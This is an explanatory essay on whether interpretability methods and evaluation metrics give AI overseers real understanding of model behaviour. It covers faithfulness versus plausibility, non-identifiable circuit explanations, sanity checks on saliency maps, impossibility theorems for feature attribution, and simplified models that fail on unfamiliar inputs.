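# Whether interpretability and evaluation metrics give overseers real understanding of AI behaviour

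## What it means to understand an AI system's behaviour

An AI system such as a chatbot or an image classifier is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on data. Engineers write the training procedure but not the rules that the finished system follows, and they mostly cannot work out those rules by inspecting the network. Fleisher (2022) points out in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that developers know how each unit of the network works, how the units connect and what training algorithm they used, yet in some sense still don't know why the system does what it does. Interpretability research tries to fill that gap by describing how a network arrives at its outputs. Evaluation tests the system from the outside, by giving it tasks and scoring its answers.

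Overseers use the results of both interpretability and evaluation. An overseer is anyone responsible for judging or correcting a system's behaviour, such as a developer's safety team, an outside auditor, a regulator, or an operator who runs the system for its own customers. Overseers have to decide whether to release a model, perhaps with some functions switched off, whether a dangerous answer was a fluke or calls for an investigation, and whether retraining has removed a fault or the fault survives on inputs that nobody tried. Even an overseer who has read ten thousand transcripts has to judge how the system will behave in conversations they haven't seen.

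### What overseers look at

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by weights set during training, adds the results, and passes on a signal if the sum is high enough. When Fleisher wrote, some networks had hundreds of billions of connections between units. The numbers a network computes while processing an input are called its activations. Anyone with full access to the model can record them, but will learn almost nothing from reading the raw list.

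Researchers look for shorter descriptions of what a network computes. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that they take to stand for one concept, such as "drug doses" or "text in French". To find many features at once, they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The SAE doesn't name these features, so a language model usually writes a feature label for each one, which is a short description of what the feature responds to. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, chosen in advance, from the activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They can test the claim by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component and seeing what changes.

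Other tools ignore the model's internals. LIME, a 2016 method that Fleisher uses as his main example, produces attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. It makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by greying out patches of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application, and records the model's output for each. Then it fits a simple linear equation to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies that resemble the original input. The equation is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original model so that people can read it. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, because the wolves in its training photographs happened to appear with snow.

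Many language models also write a chain of thought, which is text produced on the way to an answer. It reads like a record of reasoning but may not be one. Evaluation produces benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of tasks, often reduced to an aggregate metric such as mean accuracy. A dashboard puts all this on one screen. By then the material has been condensed several times, from activations to features to labels to a coloured tile, and at each step a person or program has selected what to leave out.

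### A standard for understanding

Real understanding of an AI system means being able to predict what it will do in new cases, say what would change its behaviour, and recognise when one can do neither. Someone with only apparent understanding is confident but lacks these abilities. The wolf classifier is a simple example. Someone who knows that it relies on snow can predict that it will probably label a husky on a ski slope as a wolf, and that cropping out the snow might reverse the answer. They should also recognise that they don't know how it would label a wolf on pale sand, because nobody has tested that.

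Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) often define understanding by what people can do, as Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) argue for doing in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. Páez supports this approach in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arguing that attempts at explanation have no well-defined goal until researchers settle what it is for a person to understand a model. Fleisher adds that understanding comes in degrees and depends on the audience. An auditor might have a good understanding of when a model refuses requests but none of when it makes up citations.

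An overseer needs all three abilities, because each is easy to have on its own. If a model refuses 99 in 100 requests of some kind, someone who always predicts a refusal will nearly always be right without knowing which wordings get through. Knowing what would change the behaviour lets an overseer correct it. Knowing the limits of one's understanding matters most under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from the test inputs.

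Mechanistic interpretability seeks causal explanations of a network's internals. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation's accuracy, the probability it assigns to the data researchers fitted it to, from its fruitfulness, the probability it assigns to data that were unavailable when they made it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a valid explanation to yield testable predictions. They write that an explanation that only seems to match the internals gives "the illusion of model understanding".

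### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation can convince a person even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a human reader. In their example, a judge receives a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge acts on a reason that played no part in the forecast.

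Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to check, they would not have needed the explanation. Asking readers to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, even when the readers are careful.

Better performance on a task is not reliable evidence that users understand the system. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. But the highlighting is random, so it carries no information about which words mattered. Users could predict the model's errors without knowing what would change an answer. This is a good reason not to treat success at one kind of prediction as understanding.

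Faithfulness alone is not enough either. A complete table of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful account of the network, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, but no human reader could use it to predict anything. They propose a test called counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps someone predict how the model would answer a changed input. If a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also say penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, as well as being false about birds.

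The procedure runs as follows. A language model generates questions related to the explained one. A reader sees the original question, answer and explanation, and works out what answer they imply for each new question, or decides that they imply none. The experimenters drop the questions of the latter kind and compare the reader's inferences with the model's real answers. Simulation precision is the share that match:

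$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

Here $C^*$ is the set of new questions the explanation settles, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ is the answer the model gives. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A companion measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions in $C^*$, so an explanation scores higher if it settles more varied questions.

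In the 2023 experiments by Chen and colleagues, precision averaged about 80% on yes/no factual questions. In one failure, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, then denied that pork belly would be hard to find. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old, so the 80% figure should not be applied to current ones. The more durable finding is that people's ratings of how convincing the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Noise in the ratings cannot explain this, because the raters' correlation with one another was 0.388.

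The measure discards the questions that an explanation leaves open, so it does not test whether readers know when to say "I can't tell". It also lacks a baseline, and readers might have guessed many of the answers without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) addresses the missing baseline with a two-phase design that tests whether people and language-model judges predict better after seeing the explanations.

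### Why the feeling of understanding is weak evidence

Overseers could ask themselves whether they understand a system, and psychologists have some evidence on how well that works. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002 on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal account of how each of four items works. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

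People rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain something than afterwards. The overestimate was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One suggested reason is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device, such as a zip, with knowing how its parts make it work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses this confusion. An auditor who is skilled at using an interpretability dashboard could similarly mistake that skill for an understanding of the model.

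It is uncertain how far findings about objects such as can openers apply to neural networks, and experiments with readers of AI explanations are the more direct test. The drop in ratings is also not a clean measure of ignorance about one item. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that ratings also fall after people explain an unrelated phenomenon. That result gives little reason to trust the initial high ratings, since it suggests that people give them rather freely until something makes them try to explain.

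People have limited time and must decide when they have thought enough. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that they often rely on a feeling to decide, and keep thinking while they are confused but stop once things seem clear. This is reasonable most of the time, but it fails badly when something makes people feel that they understand when they don't. They then stop before they reach the flaws and are unlikely to find them later.

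On Nguyen's account, people feel that they understand something when they can easily sort cases, make connections and generate explanations. Conspiracy theories produce this feeling, and so do institutional metrics, even when nobody intends to mislead. An index that sums up a country's quality of life in one number exists for reasonable administrative purposes, but the neatness that makes it easy to administer also makes it feel more informative than it is. A dashboard of labelled features and benchmark scores has the same neatness. Engineers find out that a theory of bridge-building is bad when the bridges fall down, but a rare fault in an AI system may go unnoticed for a long time, so overseers may not find out that they have misunderstood the system.

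Nguyen presents the claim about clarity as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work, and it should be treated as one. He also considers the philosopher J. D. Trout's stricter view that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and look at whether their models predict well. Nguyen replies that this suits long scientific projects better than the hurried decisions of daily life. Overseers are often hurried too, but Trout's approach seems much better suited to the decision to release a powerful model. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends the scientific practice of preregistration, which means committing to a prediction and a method of analysis before seeing the data. An overseer can do this for a feature label with little effort, by writing down what the model should do if the label is right and then running the test.

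### Can a partly false explanation give understanding?

Nearly every explanation of a large network simplifies it, and so is strictly false. Some critics object to such explanations on this ground, and Fleisher sets out their argument as the "rationalization objection". A surrogate such as LIME's linear equation computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different answers, so the critics conclude that it probably provides no significant understanding. One group of them calls the result "ersatz understanding".

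Fleisher accepts both facts about surrogates but rejects the inference drawn from them. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas molecules never interact, yet learning it helps physics students understand pressure and volume. The false assumption helps because it makes clear that the interactions hardly matter under ordinary conditions. When LIME greys out the background of a cat photograph, it similarly marks the background as making no important difference to the answer. Fleisher concedes that simple false models are easy to build. Simplicity counts in a model's favour only if the model also fits the evidence and makes useful predictions.

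Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehoods are not harmful in themselves and asks which ones are acceptable in an explanation. She borrows a rule from the philosophy of science that an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. The ideal gas law follows this rule at low pressure and high temperature, but a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution broke it. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further, so it attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms. Sullivan applies the rule to leading attribution methods and to counterfactual explanations (which give the smallest change to an input that would reverse a decision) and finds that failure is common. Her analysis is qualitative and gives no failure rate, but it undercuts any general assurance that the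 distortions in tools like LIME are as harmless as those in the gas law.

The philosophical defence therefore allows an explanation to leave things out, and even misstate them, only if it keeps what makes a difference to the behaviour in question and its users know the range over which it holds. Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. They argue that any explanation short enough to read will fail on some input, so researchers should ask for which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Physicists can answer that question for the gas law because they know roughly where it breaks down, and they have another equation to use beyond that point. LIME gives its users more limited help by warning them when it cannot build a reasonably faithful surrogate for the case at hand.

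## Why several explanations can fit the same model

A surrogate that fits a model closely may still be a poor guide to it, because a very different surrogate can fit just as well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence singles out one value for it. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the evidence. Several theoretical results suggest that common interpretability methods don't guarantee identifiable explanations, and some of these methods produce explanations even for a network that has learned nothing.

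### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested a very large number of spots separately and didn't correct for the number of tests, so noise alone would produce some hits.

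*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights in place of the trained ones. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and checked whether those averages correlated with the sentence's sentiment, positive or negative. Some of the correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

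The correlations are easy to dismiss because the experimenters deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which they expect would remove them. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because the information it found was real. A random network still assigns each word its own arbitrary list of numbers, so the average for a sentence reflects which words are in it, and a probe can learn that "awful" turns up in bad reviews. The network did nothing to work out this information, which was already in the sentence.

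The same paper then compares the trained BERT with 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the experimenters could not statistically distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For part-of-speech labelling, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. This shows that a probe's accuracy, judged against random guessing, is weak evidence about what a network computes. BERT may still represent sentiment, because the test covered only one simple kind of probe on averaged activations, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. The paper lists similar findings for circuits and sparse autoencoders.

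An earlier warning came from tests of image classifiers. Attribution methods for images usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that explains what the classifier learned should change as the weights are replaced. The maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, didn't change at all. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomised, although the signs of the scores (whether a pixel counted for or against the answer) stopped correlating with the originals almost immediately. An edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

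In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the label.

Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests, so the problem is with particular methods, not attribution in general. Researchers have since built methods to pass these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies one of the weaker methods so that randomising the weights destroys most of the outline, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from its own classifier change greatly under the test. However, passing shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it describes the model correctly.

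### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures that people tend to lump together as "fragility":

- Estimation error means that the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or that the analyst skipped a correction such as the one for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly, as when someone fits a straight line to a sharply curved function.
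- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim arises when, for instance, a probe shows that one can read a concept from the activations and the researcher reports that the network uses it.

The BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistical practice handles estimation error, and comparison with randomised networks exposes many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to fix because more data of the same kind doesn't help.

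Several explanations can fit the same model for two reasons. The first is underspecification, which means that the data do not determine a single explanation, just as many different curves can pass through the same few points. It mainly affects attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. The second is overdetermination, which means that the network itself contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and the remedy is to intervene on the network in more ways.

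A toy case of overdetermination shows how badly careful measurement can mislead. Suppose a filter answers "yes" whenever a message contains word A or word B, and some message contains both. Delete A and the answer is still yes. Delete B instead and it is still yes. An overseer who deletes one word at a time will score both as irrelevant, although either is sufficient. A colleague who keeps one word and deletes the other will find that A fully accounts for the answer, and may stop there without noticing that B does too. Neither has made a measurement error. They would have to delete both words together to see the pattern, and the number of combinations grows fast: 30 components can be present or absent in more than a billion ways. (This is one reason why scores based on removing parts of an input need careful reading.)

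The paper gives an example of the same structure inside a network. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit that keeps only $A$, with $B$ fixed at 0, reproduces the output perfectly, as does a circuit that keeps only $B$ or one that keeps both. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and because the two nodes are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike could break it.

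More interventions can separate the candidate circuits. Setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit that keeps only $B$ wrongly predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the circuit that keeps only $A$. The circuit with both nodes matches the network in both cases. The right interventions are obvious here because somebody designed the network, but in a large trained network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

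An overseer trying to correct the model might find the $A$ circuit, verify that it reproduces the behaviour exactly, and switch it off. They would expect the behaviour to stop, but it would continue through $B$. Researchers have seen this in language models and named it the "hydra effect". When they ablate a component that looked important, other pathways compensate.

### Counting the circuits in a small network

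*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests for non-identifiability by brute force, using networks small enough that a computer can list nearly every candidate explanation. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". A mechanistic explanation has to identify which method the network uses and where in the network each step happens.

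One common strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. In this network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be validly interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations. The other strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for a place in the network that behaves like it. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places in total.

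As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow these to a single explanation either. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

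These are toy examples, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested one larger, somewhat more realistic network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which were small enough to search, but they couldn't search the first half. If the first half contains a valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209; otherwise it has none.

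### When any algorithm fits

The algorithm-first strategy relies on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. Researchers test this by running the network on one input, replacing some of its activations with those from a second input, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers also need an alignment map, a function that translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them.

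Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the test is empty: a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer can, with suitable activations, produce every output.
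- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The middle assumptions explain why the result holds. If the activations still identify the input, and any desired output can be produced by some setting of them, then a flexible enough map can look up the right setting for each case. The analyst then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

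The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't apply to random networks, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes too far when it describes a proof about them. The evidence on random networks is experimental. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm identifies the repeated name and gives the other one. With a non-linear map, it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task.

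Two further results are more encouraging. The accuracy collapsed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the sentences used to fit the map, so testing on new cases revealed that the fit was spurious. Linear maps also behaved more sensibly, since their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find it appealing to treat linear maps as the right ones but say they can't justify this formally, and there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. An analyst who uses only linear maps may miss those concepts, but allowing any map lets the analyst find whatever they were looking for.

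### What an attribution implies about nearby inputs

An overseer often wants to know what would happen if one part of an input were slightly different, for example whether a higher income would help a loan applicant, or whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. People routinely answer such questions from feature attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this inference is unreliable for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular attribution methods.

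Their theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score for feature $j$, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\mu$ is the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Advocates of these two properties present them as desirable.

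The problem arises even with a single feature. Suppose a model that uses only income approves a loan with probability 0.2 at a baseline of £20,000 and 0.8 at the applicant's income of £50,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.6, the difference between the two probabilities. But the curve through those two points could have any shape. At £50,000 it could be rising, flat or falling, and the attribution would still be 0.6. Because the attribution only compares the applicant with a distant baseline, it doesn't show what the applicant wants to know, which is how another £1,000 of income would change the probability of approval.

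The general theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary in a neighbourhood around the input, and that some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the class of possible models includes functions made of a few straight pieces outside the neighbourhood, which holds for neural networks of reasonable size. Under these assumptions, any rule that uses the attribution to guess between two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", does no better than a coin flip in the worst case, because the probabilities of recognising each behaviour add up to no more than 1.

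A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average for a very simple family of curves, and found that the sign of the attribution disagreed with the true local direction at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ordinary networks on eight standard datasets and tested how well attribution methods could tell whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model is sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only points near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

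These theorems don't apply to every attribution method, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises them as if they did. The plain gradient, for example, reliably detects sensitivity to a small enough change. The theorems prove that a user can't tell from a SHAP score alone whether it is misleading, but not that any given score is. This matters in practice because in one analysis of clinical trials, researchers took scores near zero as proof that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions, along with a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

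A dependable alternative for a precise question is to change the input many times and observe the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change faster than a known rate, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten pixels for a watermark effect, catching over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features varied together.

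### Stating the question first

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to treat an explanation as a surrogate that answers a declared set of questions, and to estimate it as a statistician would estimate anything else. The researcher states three things in advance: the distribution $\mu$ of questions that the explanation should answer (here $\mu$ ranges over questions, not baseline inputs), the set $\mathcal{E}$ of explanations allowed, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

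$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. If exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them ("either pathway suffices") instead of whichever one the software happened to return.

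The researcher also reports the uncertainty and compares the result with null models, which are versions of the network that lack the mechanism in question. A null model might have random weights throughout, random weights in one block, or the weights from an early stage of training. If $B$ null models give scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$ and the real network scores $T$, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

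With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold, so the test needn't take much compute. The choice of null model matters because each rules out a different trivial explanation.

This reporting discipline won't make an unidentifiable task identifiable. Researchers can still pick questions that favour an explanation they prefer, though readers will be able to see the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, and studies of what human users understand, which need other methods.

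Some researchers doubt that non-uniqueness is a problem. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the pragmatic view that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what a model does and lets people control it. For many purposes that seems right, since any of the 85 XOR circuits can be used to predict the network's output.

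But the two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, whereas rival circuits may not. The circuits in the two-node example predict the same behaviour in normal operation but different behaviour when someone switches a node off, and an overseer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know what happens then. So the pragmatic defence holds for the purpose that someone has stated and tested, and an overseer who moves from predicting a model to modifying it needs new tests. A useful explanation also needs to be compared with a baseline, because even a probe on a random network can help sort film reviews.

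This theory doesn't establish how often the failures happen in practice. A proof that misleading cases exist among all the functions a network could represent doesn't show how often training produces one, and Sutter and colleagues' proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the perfect map from limited data. In the small experiments on logic-gate networks, the number of rival explanations rose with network size and fell with the number of tasks. A modern language model has vastly more of both, so it isn't clear in which direction to extrapolate. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence of how often the failures occur. Measuring the failure rate requires running the methods on trained models where researchers can check the answers independently.

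## Simplified summaries that hide local behaviour

Suppose a hospital has a model that gives each patient a risk score, and an overseer wants to know how the score depends on the dose of a drug. For half the patients, every extra milligram raises the score by one point. For the other half, it lowers the score by one point. If everyone's dose goes up by 10 mg, the average change in the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) = 0$$

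A chart of the average score against the dose is therefore a flat line, and a dashboard might label it "no effect". The average is correct, but using it to predict any individual patient's score gives an error of 10 points. An overseer who trusted the chart would also have no reason to check the dose when a patient's score seemed wrong.

### Average curves, surrogates and stability

Statisticians call this chart a partial dependence plot. To draw it, the software sets the dose to some value $x$ for every patient in a dataset, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, and averages the model's outputs:

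$$\text{PD}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, z_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $z_i$ is the rest of patient $i$'s record and $n$ is the number of patients. Repeating the calculation for a range of doses gives the curve.

Goldstein and colleagues designed individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots in 2015 to expose the problem. An ICE plot skips the averaging and draws $f(x, z_i)$ as a separate line for each patient, so the hospital's overseer would see half the lines rise and half fall. Colouring the lines by another part of the record, such as kidney function, may show what separates the two groups. Each line shows the model's actual outputs, so it answers a what-if question directly. The impossibility theorems show that SHAP scores can't reliably do this. But ICE plots vary only one input at a time, and some of the records they create may be unrealistic, such as a baby on an adult dose.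 A reader could also easily miss three lines that go the wrong way in a plot of 10,000.

Another common summary is a global surrogate, such as a short decision tree, which people fit to the original model's outputs over a whole dataset instead of around a single input as LIME does. Its makers usually report the fit as one number. For yes/no decisions, this is the share of cases on which the two models agree. For numerical outputs, it is often

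$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\big)^2}$$

where $x_i$ is now the whole of record $i$, $g$ is the surrogate and $\bar{f}$ is the average output. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than guessing the average every time.

If the dose were the only thing that affected the hospital's scores, $R^2$ would reveal the flat line, because a surrogate that ignored the dose would have an $R^2$ of 0. But suppose age and medical history account for 99% of the variance in the scores, and the dose for only 1%. A surrogate that ignores the dose can then have an $R^2$ of 0.99 and still be useless for predicting what happens when a patient's dose triples. Agreement rates and averages over evaluation results have a similar weakness. If a surrogate for a loan model matches it on 9,800 applications but fails on all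 200 from self-employed people, the agreement rate is 98%, the same as if the 200 errors were scattered at random.

Recomputing summaries on slightly different data might catch bad ones. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, did this for global interpretations of tabular data. To study rankings of which inputs matter most, they randomly split each dataset into training and test parts 100 times, trained new models each time and compared the rankings. One of their measures, average overlap, is the average of the shares of inputs that two rankings have in common in the top one, the top two and so on. If one ranking is income, age, debt and the other is age, income, debt, the shares are 0, 1 and 1, so the average overlap is 0.67.

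The rankings of important inputs were often unstable, and less stable than the models' predictions. On a genetic dataset, one method scored over 0.9 and all the others scored below 0.3. Different methods also tended to disagree about the same data. More accurate models did not reliably have more stable rankings, so high test accuracy is no reason to trust a ranking.

Part of this instability may reflect real differences between models, because each split produces a new model, and two models can make similar predictions from different inputs. The result therefore casts more doubt on general claims, such as "income matters most to models of this kind", than on claims about one fixed model. A summary can also be stable without being right. The hospital's flat line, for example, would look much the same in every large sample of patients.

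### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers who study a network's internals also simplify before they interpret, often by reducing the activations to the few dimensions that vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network simplified in this way still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

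They used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer's attention heads control how much information each position in a text receives from earlier positions. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another called a key for each earlier position, and gives the most weight to positions whose keys best match the query.

The first models were tiny, with two layers, one attention head per layer, and 32-dimensional keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues trained them on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To complete a string such as `([]{}`, the model has to find the unclosed opening bracket. The trained models seemed to do this much as a human-written algorithm does. The first layer calculated each position's nesting depth, and the second used the depth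 to find the matching bracket.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer in three ways:

- They projected the keys and queries onto the few directions that captured most of the variation in 1,000 training strings, using a technique called singular value decomposition.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They replaced the usual spread of attention weights with one-hot attention, which puts all the weight on the best-matching position.

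Each simplification gives a working model, so the researchers could run it beside the original and count how often the two made the same prediction. Some test strings used patterns of opening and closing brackets from training, but with different bracket types. Others had new patterns, or deeper nesting than in training.

The simplified model, which kept only four of the 32 dimensions, agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for seen patterns. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model diverged considerably. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap. Anyone who relied on either simplification would have underestimated how well the original generalizes to unseen patterns.

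One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model well on seen and unseen patterns, but on deeper nesting it did slightly better than the original, which was about 75% accurate. So an overseer can't correct for the error by assuming that a model is always more capable than its summary. A simplification that passes one test of generalisation may also fail another.

The gap appeared even on ordinary inputs. When Friedman and colleagues drew new strings from the training distribution, almost all had unseen patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those on long strings with unseen patterns. The near-perfect agreement came from strings with seen patterns, which were unusually easy and at most 30 symbols long.

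The simplified models tended to pick positions an even number of places away from the right one. One of the most prominent patterns in the keys and queries was whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and the simplification seems to have kept this pattern but discarded finer information about depth. The coarse information is probably enough for simple strings, but harder ones need the finer information.

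A second experiment used larger models, with four layers and 16 attention heads in total, trained to predict the next character in Java functions. Friedman and colleagues reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and examined cases where the original model was correct. The simplified models agreed with the original consistently less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gaps were largest where the model had to use a specific piece of earlier text precisely, as when closing a bracket or repeating a variable's name. They were smaller for spaces and Java keywords, perhaps because those depend more on the immediate context.

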